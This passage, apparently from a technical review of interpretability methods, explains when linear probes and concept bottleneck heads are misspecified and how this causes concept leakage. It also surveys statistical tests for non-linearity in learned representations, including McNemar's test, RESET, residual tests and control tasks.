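Perfect training still wouldn't guarantee the best linear accuracy, because logistic regression minimises log loss rather than maximising accuracy. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the model's probability for the correct label, so one confident mistake raises the loss by more than several confident correct answers lower it.

On balanced exclusive-or, logistic regression does no better than guessing, even though a linear probe can classify 75% of the pictures correctly. The linear score c₁ + c₂ − 0.5 reaches that accuracy, since it is negative for (0, 0) and positive for the other three combinations. Its only error is on (1, 1), whose label is 0, but it gives that combination its highest score, 1.5. This raises its log loss to 0.781, compared with ln 2, or 0.693, for a probe that gives every picture a probability of one half. Logistic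 regression minimizes log loss, so it fits the constant probability instead.

The four combinations are never perfectly balanced in a random sample, so the fitted weights are small but not zero, and their signs determine the accuracy. To first order, a probe trained on a nearly balanced sample is right on exactly the combinations that make up more than a quarter of the training pictures.

| Training pictures with (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | Training pictures with (1, 1) | Accuracy on a balanced test set |
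|---|---|---|
| 10,100 each | 9,700 | 75% |
| 9,900 each | 10,300 | 25% |

The two training sets are almost the same, but one probe is right three times as often as the other. If two combinations are slightly too common and two slightly too rare, the accuracy is 50%. A researcher who repeats the experiment with different random samples could see all three accuracies and suspect a bug. They can recognize this effect from the predicted probabilities, which are all close to one half.

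For this reason, it helps to report the log loss next to the accuracy. When there are few combinations, a researcher can also search directly for the linear classifier with the fewest errors by adding a yes-or-no variable to the linear program for each combination, recording whether the classifier may get it wrong. The result is an integer program, which is generally slower to solve but manageable for 32 or 64 combinations.

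### Weights on separable labels

When a label is linearly separable, a linear probe can classify every combination correctly, but unpenalised logistic regression has no finite best weights, as Albert and Anderson proved in *On the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Logistic Regression Models* (1984). If a classifier gets every combination right, doubling its weights and constant moves every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so the weights grow for as long as training continues.

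A penalty on large weights stops this growth, but the result then depends on the penalty. For the simplest case, where the label is y = c₁ and the concept is balanced, the table shows the weight w that minimises the average log loss plus (λ/2)w², with no penalty on the constant.

| Penalty λ | Weight on c₁ | Probability of label 1 when c₁ is true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 69% | 100% |
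| 0.01 | 4.6 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 8.2 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 12.1 | 99.8% | 100% |

The relation between concept and label is the same in every row, and only the researcher's setting changes. Training length also affects the weight. With no penalty and a fixed step size, taking ten times as many gradient steps eventually adds about 4.6 to it. A concept may therefore have a large weight in one study and a small one in another only because the probes were trained for different lengths of time. The ratios between weights are more stable, but they can also change with the penalty when several concepts matter.

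The problem can also occur when the label isn't linearly separable. Albert and Anderson also describe quasi-complete separation, in which a linear rule separates some of the cases perfectly and leaves the rest tied between classes. With the modified dSprites label, for example, the shape concept separates classes 0 to 3 from classes 4 to 7 without error, so the weights on shape keep growing even though the probe never classifies all the squares and ellipses correctly. A researcher who treats those weights as measures of each concept's importance would overstate the role of shape.

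### Missing and correlated combinations

Every accuracy so far assumes that all the concept combinations are in the data. When one is missing, a misspecified probe can look perfect.

This happened earlier with exclusive-or when the data had no pictures of (1, 1). Because a linear classifier's score s is affine, its value on the missing combination follows from the other three:

s(1, 1) = s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) − s(0, 0).

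The first two terms on the right are positive and s(0, 0) is negative, so s(1, 1) is larger than the probe's score on any picture it was trained on. Any linear classifier that labels all three combinations correctly therefore mislabels the fourth with high confidence. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 90% on each of the three combinations, it gives the wrong label a probability of 99.9% on the missing one.

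The lookup table and the neural network don't reveal this error, because the table has no entry for (1, 1) and the network's output there depends on how it generalises. All three models can score 100% on a test set that also lacks (1, 1), so the researcher has to count the pictures for each combination before comparing the models.

The modified dSprites label has the same problem. Only one set of four combinations prevents a linear classifier from fitting it, so the label becomes linearly separable if any one of the four is missing. A dataset could therefore contain 31 of the 32 combinations and still show no sign of misspecification.

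The correlated versions of the benchmarks can create such gaps. In dSprites(1), Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give each shape its own random set of three scales. If the values in their printed rule are numbered from 1, squares and ellipses each draw three of the four smallest scales, and hearts draw from all six. Squares and ellipses each have a 1/4 chance of getting exactly the three smallest scales, so both do with probability 1/16. In that case, no picture has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, which removes 10000 and 10110 from the data and makes the modified label separable.

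Usually, the combinations become rarer instead of disappearing. On average, only a quarter of the squares and ellipses in dSprites(1) are large, compared with half on the full grid, so the share of pictures with the combination 10000 falls from 4.2% to 2.1%. The accuracy of a linear classifier that gets only this combination wrong would rise from 95.8% to 97.9%, although the label's formula hasn't changed.

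Later versions add restrictions on orientation and position, which have 40 and 32 values. A random draw from so many values is very unlikely to leave out a whole half of the range, so these restrictions mostly change how often each combination appears. The same is true of most factors in 3D Shapes.

Correlation between concepts is less harmful when a linear probe has the right form. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They made pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and a science domain, occur together more often in the training data, then trained logistic probes to read each concept from the activations of two language models. The probes' outputs tracked the true concepts about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and less well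 beyond that.

These probes read concepts from activations instead of predicting a label from concepts, and Mueller and colleagues had first checked that a linear probe could detect each concept accurately. Their threshold therefore shouldn't be applied to a misspecified probe. In the exclusive-or example, a change of a few hundred pictures in 40,000 moved the accuracy from 75% to 25%.

They also note that no method can tell two perfectly correlated concepts apart without further assumptions, but that a few examples in which the concepts differ make it possible in principle. The same limit applies to a probe on true concepts. If c₁ and c₂ are always equal in the data, the fit determines only the sum of their weights, and how that sum is split between them depends on the penalty.

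On a generated benchmark, testing on the full grid avoids these problems and requires no images when the inputs are the true concepts. The researcher lists all 32 combinations for dSprites or all 64 for 3D Shapes, computes each label from the formula, and applies the fitted probe to each combination. This works even if the probe was trained on a correlated version of the dataset. The researcher should report the accuracy with every combination weighted equally alongside the accuracy on the original data, and list the combinations the probe gets wrong. With natural images, the researcher can't fill in the missing combinations but can still list the ones that occur and limit any claim about linearity to those.

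## What a misspecified linear head does to a concept bottleneck model

When a linear head receives the true concepts and can't fit the label, its accuracy is low. In joint training, the encoder learns alongside the head and can change the head's inputs. The model may then reach high accuracy by storing in its concept activations the interaction between concepts that the head can't represent, so the activations encode more than the concepts they are named after.

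### How the interaction gets into the concepts

Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two balanced, independent concepts, and the encoder outputs their soft activations ĉ₁ and ĉ₂, each between 0 and 1. Joint training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

If the activations equal the true concepts, the concept loss is zero, but a linear head can't get the label loss below the 0.693 calculated earlier. Changing the activations can lower the label loss, so unless the head's weights are exactly zero, this loss also sends a gradient to the encoder. The table shows a possible result, using activations chosen by hand.

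| c₁ | c₂ | Label | ĉ₁ | ĉ₂ | ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ | Below 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | no |

The activation for concept 1 now depends on concept 2. When c₁ is false, ĉ₁ is 0.4 or 0.1, and when c₁ is true, it is 0.6 or 0.9. Every activation is still on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. The rule "ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ is below 0.75" is linear and predicts every label correctly, although no linear head can exceed 75% on the true concepts.

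The shifted activations have an average concept loss of 0.31, while the label loss can fall close to zero as the head's weights grow. If the concept loss is averaged over the two concepts, the total loss is lower with the shifted activations than with the true values whenever λ is below about 2.2.

The head can separate the labels with a much smaller increase in concept loss if it receives logits, the unbounded scores that a model normally converts into probabilities. Suppose the four rows have logits (−5, −5), (−20, 5), (5, −20) and (20, 20). Their sums are −10, −15, −15 and 40, so a cut at −12.5 separates the labels. Every concept prediction is correct with at least 99.3% confidence, and λ would have to be about 200 before the true concept values gave a lower total loss. This fits Parisini and colleagues' finding that raising λ reduced leakage less in models with logits than in models with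 soft probabilities.

Leakage can occur even when the head is well specified. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with the label "c₁ or c₂", which a linear head can fit. At λ = 1, the activation for concept 1 already varied with the other concept and the label. At λ = 0.01, its distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's. A misspecified head adds another incentive for leakage, because the model can't reach high accuracy without it.

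Independent training removes the incentive, since the encoder never receives the label loss. The misspecified head then simply has low accuracy.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two leakage scores using mutual information I and entropy H, the uncertainty in a quantity. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)).

It measures how much more the learned concept reveals about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the uncertainty in the label. The interconcept leakage between concepts i and j is

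ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

ICL measures how much more information two learned concepts share than the corresponding true concepts do. Averaging CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts gives one score of each type for the whole model.

In the exclusive-or table, both scores reach their maximum of 1. The true c₁ gives no information about the label or c₂, but ĉ₁ has a different value in each row, so it determines both the label and ĉ₂.

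Their third measure, the intervention score, concerns what happens when a person corrects the concepts:

S_int = (accuracy of a head trained separately on the true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own head when given the true concepts).

The first term is the reference accuracy. Subtracting from 100% instead would count the head's inability to fit the label against the model twice.

In the example, replacing ĉ₁ with its true value lowers the label accuracy from 100% to 50%, and replacing both activations lowers it to 25%. With the best linear head as the reference, S_int is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the reference is instead a logistic regression that scores only 50%, S_int falls to 0.25 for the same model. A poorly fitted reference head therefore makes S_int understate the leakage. This matters for the modified dSprites label, where the reported reference accuracy was well below the best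 a linear head can achieve.

Parisini and colleagues compared the leakage scores with S_int on eight datasets, counting correlated versions of a dataset separately. The correlation between S_int and CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and between S_int and ICL from 0.41 to 0.86. They warn that although a high S_int reliably indicates leakage in an ordinary bottleneck model, a low one doesn't rule it out.

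Not every definition of leakage covers this case. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also compares the label information in learned and true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor on the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. That predictor can be non-linear, so it scores 100% on exclusive-or, and the measured leakage is zero even though the concepts in the table leak as much as possible. This definition detects leakage that compensates for missing concepts but misses leakage that only compensates for a misspecified head.

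### Why concept accuracy misses leakage

Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an activation falls, so the activation's exact value can leak extra information without affecting accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already seen this on a toy dataset with three independent concepts. Two models, one with soft activations and one with logits, had nearly the same concept and label accuracies, but the learned concepts were much more correlated in one model than in the other.

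Parisini and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models with matching accuracies and different intervention scores.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
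| 3D Shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The reference accuracy on the 3D Shapes task is 1.000, so an S_int of 0.674 means the second model gets only about 33% of labels right when it receives the true concepts. Correcting its concepts would make its predictions worse, even though the 3D Shapes models look perfect by either accuracy.

This pair of models shows that severe leakage may not be visible in accuracy. The models differed in the strength of concept supervision, but both had a multilayer head and the original label, so a misspecified head didn't cause the leakage.

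The dSprites rows also show that, contrary to the earlier expectation, the idealised 67% limit doesn't apply to the trained encoder. If the average accuracy over five concepts is 0.993, the accuracy for orientation must be at least 0.965, so the encoder can detect the tilts of a few degrees that distinguish lookalike squares and ellipses.

### The experiment with misspecified heads

To test the effect of the head, Parisini and colleagues trained soft models with a linear head on the original and modified labels of TabularToy, dSprites and 3D Shapes. They used low, intermediate and high values of λ, which gave nine comparisons, and trained each kind of model five times. They counted a comparison as showing more leakage if both CTL and ICL were higher with high statistical confidence, or if one was higher and the other was statistically compatible.

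By this criterion, the modified label led to more leakage in seven of the nine comparisons. Strong concept supervision generally didn't make up for the extra leakage. Removing concepts instead of modifying the label led to more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The result fits the mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than seven out of nine suggests. The nine comparisons involve only three modified labels, and the TabularToy label is linearly separable as printed. If the experiment used the printed label, the three TabularToy comparisons don't test misspecification. Without them, the count is between four and six out of six, depending on which datasets the two exceptions came from.

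The modified dSprites label also has a different class balance, and each true concept is less informative about it on average, which lowers the baseline that CTL subtracts. If the learned concepts were equally informative about both labels, the lower baseline would make CTL about 0.06 higher for the modified label, even if the form of the head made no difference.

A cleaner experiment would keep the modified label and change only the head. Both models would then have the same class balance and baseline information, so extra leakage in the linear model would be due to its head. The reversal labels described earlier would be a second check. The published comparison makes it plausible that misspecified heads cause leakage on these benchmarks, but doesn't measure how much of the increase is due to them.

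### Remedies and their costs

Parisini and colleagues recommend comparing heads on the true concepts before building the full model. If a non-linear head does much better than a linear one, the designer has four main options.

**A non-linear head** removes the misspecification, but it no longer has one readable weight per concept and class. Turan and colleagues compared linear and non-linear heads on the same concept activations from a fixed, pretrained extractor. Two of their datasets, CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, contain generated scenes whose classes depend on combinations of objects. Another, COCOLogic, contains photographs whose classes are defined by logical rules.

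| Dataset | Linear head | Non-linear head |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.1% | 97.8% |
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 69.0% |

The gain from a non-linear head is large where the class rules combine several concepts and negligible on ImageNet. Some of it may come from extra information leaked into the activations rather than from real interactions between concepts, because a flexible head can also use that information more easily than a linear one. Turan and colleagues recover some interpretability by having a second network choose a small set of concepts for each image and giving the non-linear head only those. Training then takes more compute and is less stable.

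*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a head made of learned curves, called a KAN, and suggests that it reduces the pressure on the concept layer to store extra information. But a single KAN layer only applies a curve to each input and adds the results. When an input can only be 0 or 1, a straight line fits any such curve exactly, so on ground-truth binary concepts this layer is no more expressive than a linear head and can't fit exclusive-or without a second layer.

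**A model can pass hard binary concepts to the head.** If the encoder trains independently and the model rounds each activation to 0 or 1, the head receives none of the extra detail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc information bottleneck. In the exclusive-or table, rounding restores the true concepts and limits a linear head to 75% accuracy. The head is still misspecified, but researchers can now see the problem as low accuracy. Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, so the head treats an activation of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

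**Add interaction concepts.** A linear head can fit exclusive-or exactly if c₁c₂ is a third concept, because the label equals c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂. The modified dSprites label also needs only one extra concept, c₄c₅, which is true when the shape is in one particular quarter of the picture. For squares and ellipses, the total

4c₂ + 2c₃ − c₄ − 3c₅ − 2c₄c₅

with the earlier cut-offs of 0.5, 3.5 and 5.5 gives the right class for every combination, including 11111, the one that the best linear classifier got wrong. The earlier total for hearts doesn't need to change. None of the four products added to the label's formula contains both c₄ and c₅, so a researcher is more likely to find this remedy from the linear program's proof of failure than from the formula.

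The model can compute the product from the predicted concepts, so no new annotations are needed and correcting c₄ automatically updates the product. Choosing which products to include is difficult because the number of pairs grows from 10 for five concepts to 6,216 for the 112 attributes in the bird dataset. As Turan and colleagues warned, added concepts can also be hard to interpret, although "in this quarter of the picture" is easy to understand.

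A designer can accept lower accuracy, train the linear head on the true concepts, and report its errors. This may suit settings where people need to correct the concepts and can tolerate mistakes.

Raising λ is a less reliable fix. Even with the original labels, Parisini and colleagues found that leakage stopped falling before it reached zero and sometimes rose again at very high λ. On TabularToy with λ at 10, 20 or 50, only three of the five training runs at each setting reached label accuracy above 90%.

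### When the encoder is linear too

The models above have non-linear encoders. Many recent bottleneck models instead take features from a pretrained vision network and use a linear layer to turn them into concept scores. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if the head is also linear, the two layers collapse into one. With image features z, concept weights W_c and head weights W_f, the model computes

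W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z = Wz,

which is an ordinary linear probe on the features.

The number of concepts limits which probes W can represent. With five concepts, W has rank at most five, so the choice of concepts still constrains the prediction. If there are at least as many concepts as features, and the concepts' weight vectors span the feature space, then for any linear probe there is a head that reproduces it, regardless of what the concepts are named.

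Tapli and colleagues tested this by replacing relevant concepts with random strings of letters. The linear model's accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, was still above 85%. High accuracy was therefore not evidence that the model was using meaningful concepts.

To fix this, they replaced the linear encoder with two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. With relevant concepts, the non-linear model reached 82.3%, or 85.5% when it was also trained to match a linear probe on the original features. That probe scored 91.3%, so the fix lowers accuracy by about 6 to 9 points.

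The ReLU doesn't fully remove the collapse. Tapli and colleagues' abstract describes a non-linear layer between the concept activations and the classifier, but their method puts the ReLU inside the encoder. The model computes W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁z), and W_f and W₂ still merge into one matrix, so the model is a linear probe on the encoder's hidden layer. The concept set has more influence than before because the encoder first learns to predict the concept scores, which shapes that hidden layer. But with meaningless strings as concepts, accuracy falls 25 points from 85.5% to about 60%, when guessing would give 1%. Tapli and colleagues say that these models need further checks for leakage.

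Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a more general reason for caution. They consider concept scores made by projecting the features in random directions and applying an invertible non-linear function such as tanh. If the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace and there are at least m random concepts, a flexible head can undo the function, recover the original features exactly and then apply the original classifier. Adding a non-linearity therefore can't guarantee that predictions depend on what the concepts mean. This result doesn't directly refute the ReLU remedy, because a ReLU isn't invertible and the remedy uses a linear head. To check what the concepts mean, Schmalwasser and colleagues compare the learned concepts directly with the true ones, which are known in generated benchmarks.

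## Testing for non-linearity when the probe reads a learned representation

When the inputs are true concepts, there are only 32 or 64 combinations, so a linear program can determine whether a linear probe fits. A network's activations are continuous, and a layer often has hundreds or thousands of them. Almost every picture produces different activations, so nobody can list all the possible inputs, and a lookup table would be useless for new pictures.

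If the linear program has no solution for a sample of pictures, it still follows that no linear classifier labels them all correctly, though a single mislabelled picture can be enough to cause this. Finding a solution may mean very little. A probe on the 2,048 activations in ResNet-50's last hidden layer has 2,049 parameters. If the activations are in general position, Cover's formula implies that such a probe can fit half of all possible labellings of 4,098 pictures, so it has an even chance of fitting random labels. Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* that with at least as many inputs as examples, some linear predictor matches the true probability at every example, so the model can't be misspecified unless one also assumes, for instance, that only a few inputs matter.

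For learned representations, researchers therefore use statistical tests, mostly on held-out pictures.

### Comparing a linear probe with a flexible one

The main test fits a linear probe and a more flexible one, usually a small neural network, to the same activations.

1. Split the pictures into training, validation and test sets, and use the same split for both probes.
2. Fit each probe with several settings, such as the penalty on large weights, the training length and, for the network, the number of hidden units.
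3. Choose the best settings for each probe on the validation set, with the same number of attempts for both.
4. Run the two chosen probes once on the test set, and record which pictures each gets right.
5. Repeat with different training samples and starting weights.

Equal tuning matters because choosing the penalty by cross-validation can double the variance a linear probe explains, as it did for Kutluozen and colleagues. A researcher who tunes only the flexible probe could mistake a similar gain from tuning for evidence of non-linearity.

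The flexible probe can also fit badly. One safeguard is to add a direct linear connection from the activations to its output, so it can reproduce any linear probe. If it still scores clearly lower than the linear probe, it has overfitted or trained poorly. Another safeguard is to test both probes on a label that is non-linear by design, such as "exactly one of these two activations is above its median". If the flexible probe doesn't score higher on that label, a tie on the real concept is little evidence that the linear probe is well specified.

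Suppose the test set has 5,000 images, with these results.

| | Flexible probe right | Flexible probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe right | 4,490 | 60 |
| Linear probe wrong | 210 | 240 |

The linear probe's accuracy is 91% and the flexible probe's is 94%, a gap of (210 − 60)/5,000 = 3 points. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 270 images that exactly one probe gets right. Its null hypothesis is that the two probes are equally accurate, so that such an image is equally likely to favour either one. The statistic is

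z = (210 − 60)/√(210 + 60) ≈ 9.1.

A z beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual under the null hypothesis, so chance in the choice of test images doesn't explain this gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 2.4 to 3.6 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of images would give a z of only 5.7, because that ignores how often the probes agree.

The test compares two fitted probes, so it doesn't measure how much the gap would change with new training data, which is why the fifth step is needed. It also assumes that the test images are independent, but many images in a large sample from the dSprites grid have near-copies, so 5,000 images may contain less evidence than the formula assumes.

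Two probes can also have the same accuracy while only one gives correct probabilities. Comparing their log loss on each image can detect this difference. The null hypothesis is that the average difference in loss is zero, and the test statistic is the observed average difference divided by its standard error.

### Two published comparisons

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) compares linear probes with flexible ones, which have one hidden layer of 256 units, on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. The probes read the representations of variational autoencoders, networks that compress each picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the picture from them. The two types in the table, β-VAE and FactorVAE, are designed to make each number follow a single factor. The scores are percentages averaged over the factors.

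| Dataset | β-VAE, linear | β-VAE, flexible | FactorVAE, linear | FactorVAE, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 46.2 | 89.4 | 30.8 | 77.1 |
| 3D Shapes | 79.0 | 99.8 | 65.2 | 98.1 |
| MPI3D | 51.3 | 91.3 | 46.9 | 88.6 |

Mahon and colleagues conclude that the networks spread each factor non-linearly over several activations. They give the example of a factor that equals the exclusive-or of two activations.

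Gaps of 20 to 50 points are too large to be chance, but some of the difference may come from how the probes were trained. Both used the same learning rate and 75 passes through the data, and neither was tuned separately. The probes were also classifiers, which makes ordered factors hard for the linear one. Suppose a single activation increases linearly with horizontal position, and each of the 32 positions is a class. A linear classifier can find the right class, but if the activation has a variance of 1, the class weights must range from about −290 to 290 before every correct class scores one unit above its neighbours. Training that starts from small weights could end long before they grow that large. A linear regression that predicts position as a number needs only one moderate weight, so it is a fairer first test for scale and position.

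*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) sets a minimum size for the gap instead of testing its significance. The benchmark covers 17 properties of text, such as toxicity and academic tone, in the activations of three language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most concepts have 700 training passages with the property and 700 without. The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive passage above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Agarwal flagged a concept as non-linear if a two-layer network scored at least 0.03 higher than logistic regression. The threshold is 60% of 0.05, the smallest difference the benchmark is designed to detect.

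By this rule, Agarwal flagged six of the 17 concepts on Llama and Gemma: legal formality, frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity, deference and density of negation. On Mistral, Agarwal flagged only five, because sentiment passed with a gap of 0.027. Agarwal kept the flagged concepts in the results but excluded them from the statistical ranking of methods.

The number of non-linear concepts is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself on these results, although the 0.03 rule is clear. The paper also reports that the linear probe did better on legal formality and density of negation, which should have kept both off the list. According to an appendix, Mistral passes all six.

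The negative gaps may also reflect a problem with the split. Four of the concepts with negative gaps (causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality) had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.41. Agarwal calls this near chance and attributes the negative gaps to overfitting, but with about 1,400 passages per concept, 0.39 is clearly worse than guessing. For these concepts, each negative passage is a rewritten copy of a positive one. If cross-validation put a passage in the test fold and its copy in the training folds, the probe would have trained on almost the same text with the opposite label and would tend to give the wrong answer. A flexible probe could do even worse because it memorises more easily.

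The orientation concept on dSprites carries the same risk, because an ellipse has a lookalike whose orientation is on the other side of the threshold. Both pictures should go on the same side of the train/test split. Most other near-copies share the same concept value, so they help a probe that memorises its training pictures and can inflate the flexible probe's advantage.

### Tests from regression

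Statisticians usually check a linear model by looking for structure in its residuals, which are the target values minus the predictions. The tests below come from regression problems in fields such as economics and genomics. They apply to probes in principle, whereas researchers already commonly compare linear probes with flexible ones.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Added squares and products | All q added terms have zero weight | F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − p − q)] |
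| RESET | Powers of the prediction have zero weight | The same F, with q = 2 for the square and cube |
| Residuals by concept combination | The average residual is zero in every combination | Sum of (average residual / its standard error)² |
| Generalised residual prediction | The target's probability depends on the inputs only through one sparse weighted sum | T = Σ wᵢRᵢ |

In the first two rows, RSS₀ and RSS₁ are the sums of squared residuals before and after adding the new terms, n is the number of pictures, and p is the number of parameters in the original model. If the errors are normal with equal variance, F follows an F distribution with q and n − p − q degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. For a logistic probe, the equivalent statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. This approximation fails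 when the classes are linearly separable, because no finite weights then maximize the likelihood.

**Added squares and products** suit a probe with few inputs. With 2,048 activations there are 2,048 squares and about 2.1 million products, far more terms than most probing experiments have pictures. A researcher can first reduce the activations to their 20 main directions of variation, which leaves 20 squares and 190 products, but the test then misses any non-linearity outside those directions.

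**RESET**, which James Ramsey introduced in 1969, avoids this problem. It fits the linear model, then adds only two inputs, the square and cube of the model's prediction, however many activations the layer has.

RESET tests whether the average target is a linear function of the inputs, not whether a label is linearly separable. The label "c₁ and c₂" is linearly separable, but it equals 2ŷ² − 1/8 exactly, where ŷ is the least-squares prediction, so RESET rejects the linear model. For balanced exclusive-or, every prediction is 0.5, so the powers of the predictions are constant and RESET can't detect the non-linearity. RESET is therefore better suited to continuous factors, such as scale, than to yes-or-no concepts.

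**Averaging residuals within concept combinations** tests for non-linearity using the known concepts. Suppose a probe predicts "small" on 5,000 held-out dSprites pictures, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each shape group. The residuals average +0.10 for the 1,667 hearts and −0.05 for the other shapes. Dividing these averages by their standard errors gives 13.6 and −9.6. Their squares sum to about 278, well above the 5% cut-off of 6.0 for two groups. This pattern could arise if the probe measured the white area of the picture, because shapes of the same scale can have different areas.

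The grouping has to leave out the concept that the probe predicts, since any imperfect probe predicts too low when a concept is true and too high when it is false. The grouping concepts also have to be recoverable from the activations. Otherwise, a probe of the right form can make different average errors for shapes that have the same activations. With thousands of pictures, even a slight bias from the weight penalty can produce a statistically significant result, so the size of the average residual matters too.

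An older alternative, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, groups examples by predicted probability. As Janková and colleagues explain, the test misses errors that cancel among examples with the same prediction. In the exclusive-or case, it would put every picture in one group.

Janková and colleagues developed the **generalised residual prediction test** for logistic regression and similar models. It uses a flexible model to look for patterns in the residuals.

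1. Split the pictures in half. On the first half, fit a logistic probe with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and train a flexible model, such as a random forest, to predict its residuals from the activations.
2. Fit a new logistic probe on the second half, and apply the random forest to those pictures.
3. Remove the part of the forest's predictions that a linear function of the activations could reproduce. Rescale the rest so that the squares of the resulting numbers wᵢ add up to 1.
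4. Compute T = Σ wᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is the new probe's residual on picture i divided by its estimated standard deviation.

If the linear model is right, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. In simulations with 300 examples and 10 inputs, the test detected most kinds of added squares and products more often than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test did.

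Two of the test's conditions are hard to meet on generated images. The theory requires s × log(p)/√n to be small, where s is the number of inputs that matter, p is the total number of inputs, and n is the number of pictures in each half. With 2,048 activations and 10,000 pictures in each half, the value is already 0.76 when only ten activations matter, and many networks spread a concept over more than ten. The true class probabilities must also stay away from 0 and 1, but a clear picture usually determines its concepts with certainty. The test therefore suits noisy labels better than it suits most dSprites concepts.

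For continuous targets, *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (Shah and Bühlmann, 2015) applies the same idea to linear regression. Its null hypothesis is that the linear model is correct. The test statistic measures how well a flexible method predicts the scaled residuals, and data simulated from the fitted linear model show how large the statistic would be if the null hypothesis were true. *A Two-Step Projection-Based Goodness-of-Fit Test for Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Regressions* (2024) extends model checking to cases where the inputs greatly outnumber the examples. Its null hypothesis is that the errors average zero at every input value.

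### Capacity curves and control tasks

A single comparison doesn't show how flexible the probe has to be. *DCI-ES* (2022) proposes plotting the test loss of a series of probes against their capacity, such as the number of hidden units. The table gives two invented examples.

| Representation | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 | Capacity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
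| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The most flexible probe reads the factor equally well from both representations, but the simplest probe can read it only from A. The explicitness score summarises this difference as 1 minus the normalised area between the curve and its lowest value. Before normalisation, the area is zero for A and 0.45 for B. The area is also zero if no probe can read the factor, so the score is informative only alongside the lowest loss. The curve also depends on the type of probe, because a factor that needs many hidden units in a neural network may need only a few splits in a decision tree.

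A flexible probe may also learn much of the task itself, rather than reading the answer from the representation. Hewitt and Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training a probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Several popular probes had low selectivity.

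A dSprites version of the control task could give each of the 1,024 positions a random label of 0 or 1. Each position appears with many shapes, scales and orientations, so the researcher can test the probe on new pictures with positions it saw in training. Suppose the flexible probe from the earlier example scores 80% on this control task and the linear probe scores 55%. The flexible probe's selectivity is then 94 − 80 = 14 points, and the linear probe's is 91 − 55 = 36 points.

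Despite its low selectivity, the flexible probe predicts the concept 3 points better than the linear probe on held-out pictures, so the activations contain information that the linear probe doesn't use. But a probe that can learn an arbitrary table of 1,024 labels might also compute the concept from position and other simpler features, so its success is weak evidence that the network had already computed the concept.

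### Curved storage and the wrong target

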